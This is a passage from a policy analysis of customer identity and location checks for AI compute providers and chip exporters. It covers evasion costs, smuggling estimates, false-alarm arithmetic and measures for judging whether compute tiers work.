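Identity checks may make misuse too expensive to be worthwhile, even if all of them can be beaten. In December 2025, researchers at the University of Cambridge launched the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks what sellers charge for fake accounts that have passed a phone check on more than 500 online platforms. In the year to July 2025, the average price was about $0.26 for an American account, $0.10 for a British one and $4.93 for a Japanese one. Japan's strict identity checks for phone contracts may explain part of the difference, though phone numbers probably cost more there anyway.

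At these prices, the almost 25,000 accounts that Anthropic linked to Qwen would have cost about $6,500 with American phone numbers and $123,000 with Japanese ones. Neither sum would discourage a large company. The index covers only phone checks, so it gives no price for an account verified with a passport and a selfie, or for a company with a plausible trading history.

Sellers do not always screen well, even when they know that a mistake could be catastrophic. When MIT researchers audited 38 DNA-synthesis firms in 2023, 36 filled orders that screening should have stopped.

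For compute, the cost of a false identity has to be compared with the cost of the computing. Suppose a convincing front company costs $50,000, which is only a guess. That would make $17,000 of chip time almost four times as expensive as renting it honestly, but would add less than 1% to the Shenzhen company's $5.4 million order. A check of fixed depth therefore deters small customers more than large ones, which is the wrong result if large customers are the main concern. Paperwork alone will not fix this, and the shell-company experiments suggest that it is easy to obtain. The provider has to add requirements that become harder to fake as the order grows, such as interviews with the engineers, evidence of earlier work, and a waiting period long enough to verify them.

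### Splitting, switching and owning

Customers can divide their work among providers, and a supervisor can add the parts together only if the providers' codes match. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers pool information, as American banks may do to detect fraud. They don't assume that this will happen by itself, and competing cloud companies have little commercial reason to tell each other who their largest customers are.

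Even careful checks can miss buyers who use intermediaries. Avellar and Grunewald propose that chip exporters screen high-risk customers with software that searches company records. They rate this "medium", meaning that it gives real assurance but a sophisticated actor could get round it. If the records are incomplete, the software could miss an owner who hides behind several companies. The ratings are the researchers' judgement, not test results.

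The cost of evading a threshold depends on its level. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) puts the cost of the necessary hardware at $1.6 million for 10^24 FLOP, $31 million for 10^25 and $3.8 billion for 10^26. An honest customer would pay roughly $1.7 million, $17 million and $170 million to rent the same computing. The comparison is rough because the evader keeps the hardware, but a threshold at 10^24 seems to add almost nothing to an evader's costs, while one at 10^26 multiplies them by more than 20. A higher threshold is harder to evade but misses more of the harmful uses, so no single level can both be hard to evade and cover those uses. This may be the central difficulty with compute tiers.

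A refused customer can also go to another supplier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists moving to another jurisdiction as one of the main ways to get around customer checks. Allison and Triolo observe that Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu already compete with American clouds, notably in poorer countries. The American rule covers data centres abroad only as long as their operators prefer American chips.

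Identity checks by computing providers do not reach people who own their chips. Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in a 2025 study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached the country in three months. If the 140,000 chips were all H100s, they would total about 2.2 billion TPP, more than 180 times the capacity at which the November rule applies to rentals. The chips presumably went to many buyers rather than into one giant cluster. Even so, a large amount of computing power can escape a system that already expects sellers to know their customers.

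The exporters' checks mostly consisted of collecting documents, according to Avellar and Grunewald, and chips often pass through a few large distributors to many small resellers. The original seller is generally not liable for what a reseller does unless it knows what the reseller is planning. As with criminal money, the estimate cannot show how many more chips would have gone to China without the checks, and its range is too wide to tell whether enforcement is improving.

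Governments could check where chips are as well as who buys them. Advanced AI chips contain a secret key that can prove their identity. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a ten-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald cite a cost of under $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. They rate the method highly but acknowledge that someone trying to evade the check could distort the timing. Nvidia is developing a version, and a bill requiring location checks on exported chips passed a House committee unanimously in March 2026.

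Officials could also pick chips at random by serial number and ask owners to send them in within a day or two. If a data centre had diverted 5% of its chips, the chance that 60 random requests would miss all of them is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. This would be cheaper for officials than inspecting in person, and inspections can also fail. American prosecutors have charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged smuggling scheme that involved deceiving inspectors.

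Location checks would reduce chip smuggling, but they do not identify the user. Even if a chip is in its authorised location, such as a Malaysian data centre, anyone could be using it. Identity and location checks therefore complement each other, and neither is sufficient alone.

### Ten malicious customers among 100,000

Most customers of any provider are honest, so even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms. If ten of a provider's 100,000 customers are malicious, a check that catches 90% of malicious customers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones will flag nine malicious customers and about 1,000 honest ones. Only about 0.9% of the flags will be correct.

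A provider that refused everyone on the list would turn away about 111 honest customers for each malicious one. Reviewing each customer for five hours instead would take about 5,000 hours, or three employees working for a year. If the reviewers also catch 90% of malicious customers and clear 99% of honest ones, and their mistakes are independent of the first check's, they would flag eight malicious customers and ten honest ones, so 45% of those flagged would be malicious. The true share would be lower because the two checks tend to make the same mistakes, since a good front company will get past both the software and the employee. Goemans and colleagues similarly think that cloud monitoring looks most promising when several signals coincide, such as suspicious content and a spike in computing use.

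If the provider applies the original check only to its 300 largest customers, the outcome depends on how many of the ten malicious customers are among them.

| Malicious customers among the largest 300 | Expected number caught | Honest customers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03, the same rate as among all customers | 0.03 | 3 | 0.9% |
| 3 | 2.7 | 3 | 48% |
| 10 | 9 | 2.9 | 76% |

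The flags in the lower rows are more reliable only because of the assumption that malicious customers are concentrated among the large ones, in other words that harmful uses need a lot of compute. Checking fewer people would not by itself improve them. If three of the ten malicious customers are large, about half the flags are correct, which is quite workable, but the other seven malicious customers face no check.

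Large malicious customers are also likely to be better prepared. If the check catches only half of them, the share of correct flags in the middle row falls to about one in three.

Checking only the largest customers would still save money. At an assumed $5,000 per customer, checking everyone costs $500 million, while checking the largest 300 costs $1.5 million. Even if a provider spent $20,000 on each of the 300, enough for interviews and a search of foreign company records, the total would be $6 million. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) applies the same logic to treaties and would begin by excluding as much as possible of the compute that could not support a large training run. Allison and Triolo note that officials could likewise argue that the AI training reports in the 2024 American proposal would at first concern only a handful of foreign companies.

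Some drawbacks of customer checks remain even when few customers are checked. Allison and Triolo describe French experts who warned their president that American customer checks could expose trade secrets and reinforce American dominance in AI. They suggest that developers could report to their own governments, which would share selected information. Goemans and colleagues cite an objection that customer checks on the cloud conflict with privacy rules, and say that nobody has investigated in depth whether cloud-level governance is legally and commercially feasible.

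Exclusion is another problem. Banks have dropped whole countries to reduce their risk, and Nazzari and Reuter's review discusses South Sudan, which struggles to get international finance because it cannot meet the FATF standards. A compute provider with two customers in such a country might drop both without examining either. The fifth premise seems sound for checks on a few hundred companies that already spend millions, provided that refused customers are told why and have their cases reviewed, but it looks weak for checks on all 100,000.

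### Measuring whether a tier works

A supervisor that wanted evidence would need six measurements.

| Measure | What to count | What exists for compute |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of all compute suitable for the harmful use that is subject to the checks | Billing records for rented chips; rough estimates for smuggled ones |
| False acceptance | Share of test customers who should fail but get chips | Apparently nothing published |
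| False rejection | Share of honest customers refused or delayed, by country and size | Apparently nothing published |
| Added cost to an evader | Cost of getting the computing despite the check, less the honest price | Modelled hardware costs; prices of phone-verified accounts as a loose guide |
| Displacement | Share of refused customers who obtain similar computing elsewhere | No figure for rentals; smuggling estimates show only that it happens |
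| Time to detection | Days from the start of a job until someone acts on it | No systematic figures |

A tier can score well on one measure because it scores badly on another. When Anthropic shut down Fable 5 in June 2026, it excluded every unauthorised foreign user, but also every honest user. A provider that checks only registered charities might have very low error rates but almost no coverage.

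False acceptance is the most practical gap to fill. A provider cannot work out its false acceptance rate from the number of malicious customers it has caught, because it does not know how many it missed. Measuring the rate requires test customers whose true status the testers know, as in the shell-company experiments and the US government's tests of document checks. Researchers would have to agree the tests with a supervisor beforehand, and they could stop each one before the provider switched on any chips. A modest number of tests gives only a rough estimate. If a provider catches 27 of 30 test customers, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 98%.

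Measuring displacement requires following customers after they are refused, which no single provider can do. The November 2026 rule gives BIS a chance to compare how much computing the restricted companies rent before and after the February 2027 licensing deadline. BIS could also look for matching increases just below 12 million TPP, at suppliers outside its reach, and in the estimates of smuggled chips. A fall in licensed rentals without any of these increases would be the first good evidence that a customer check had reduced anyone's access to compute.
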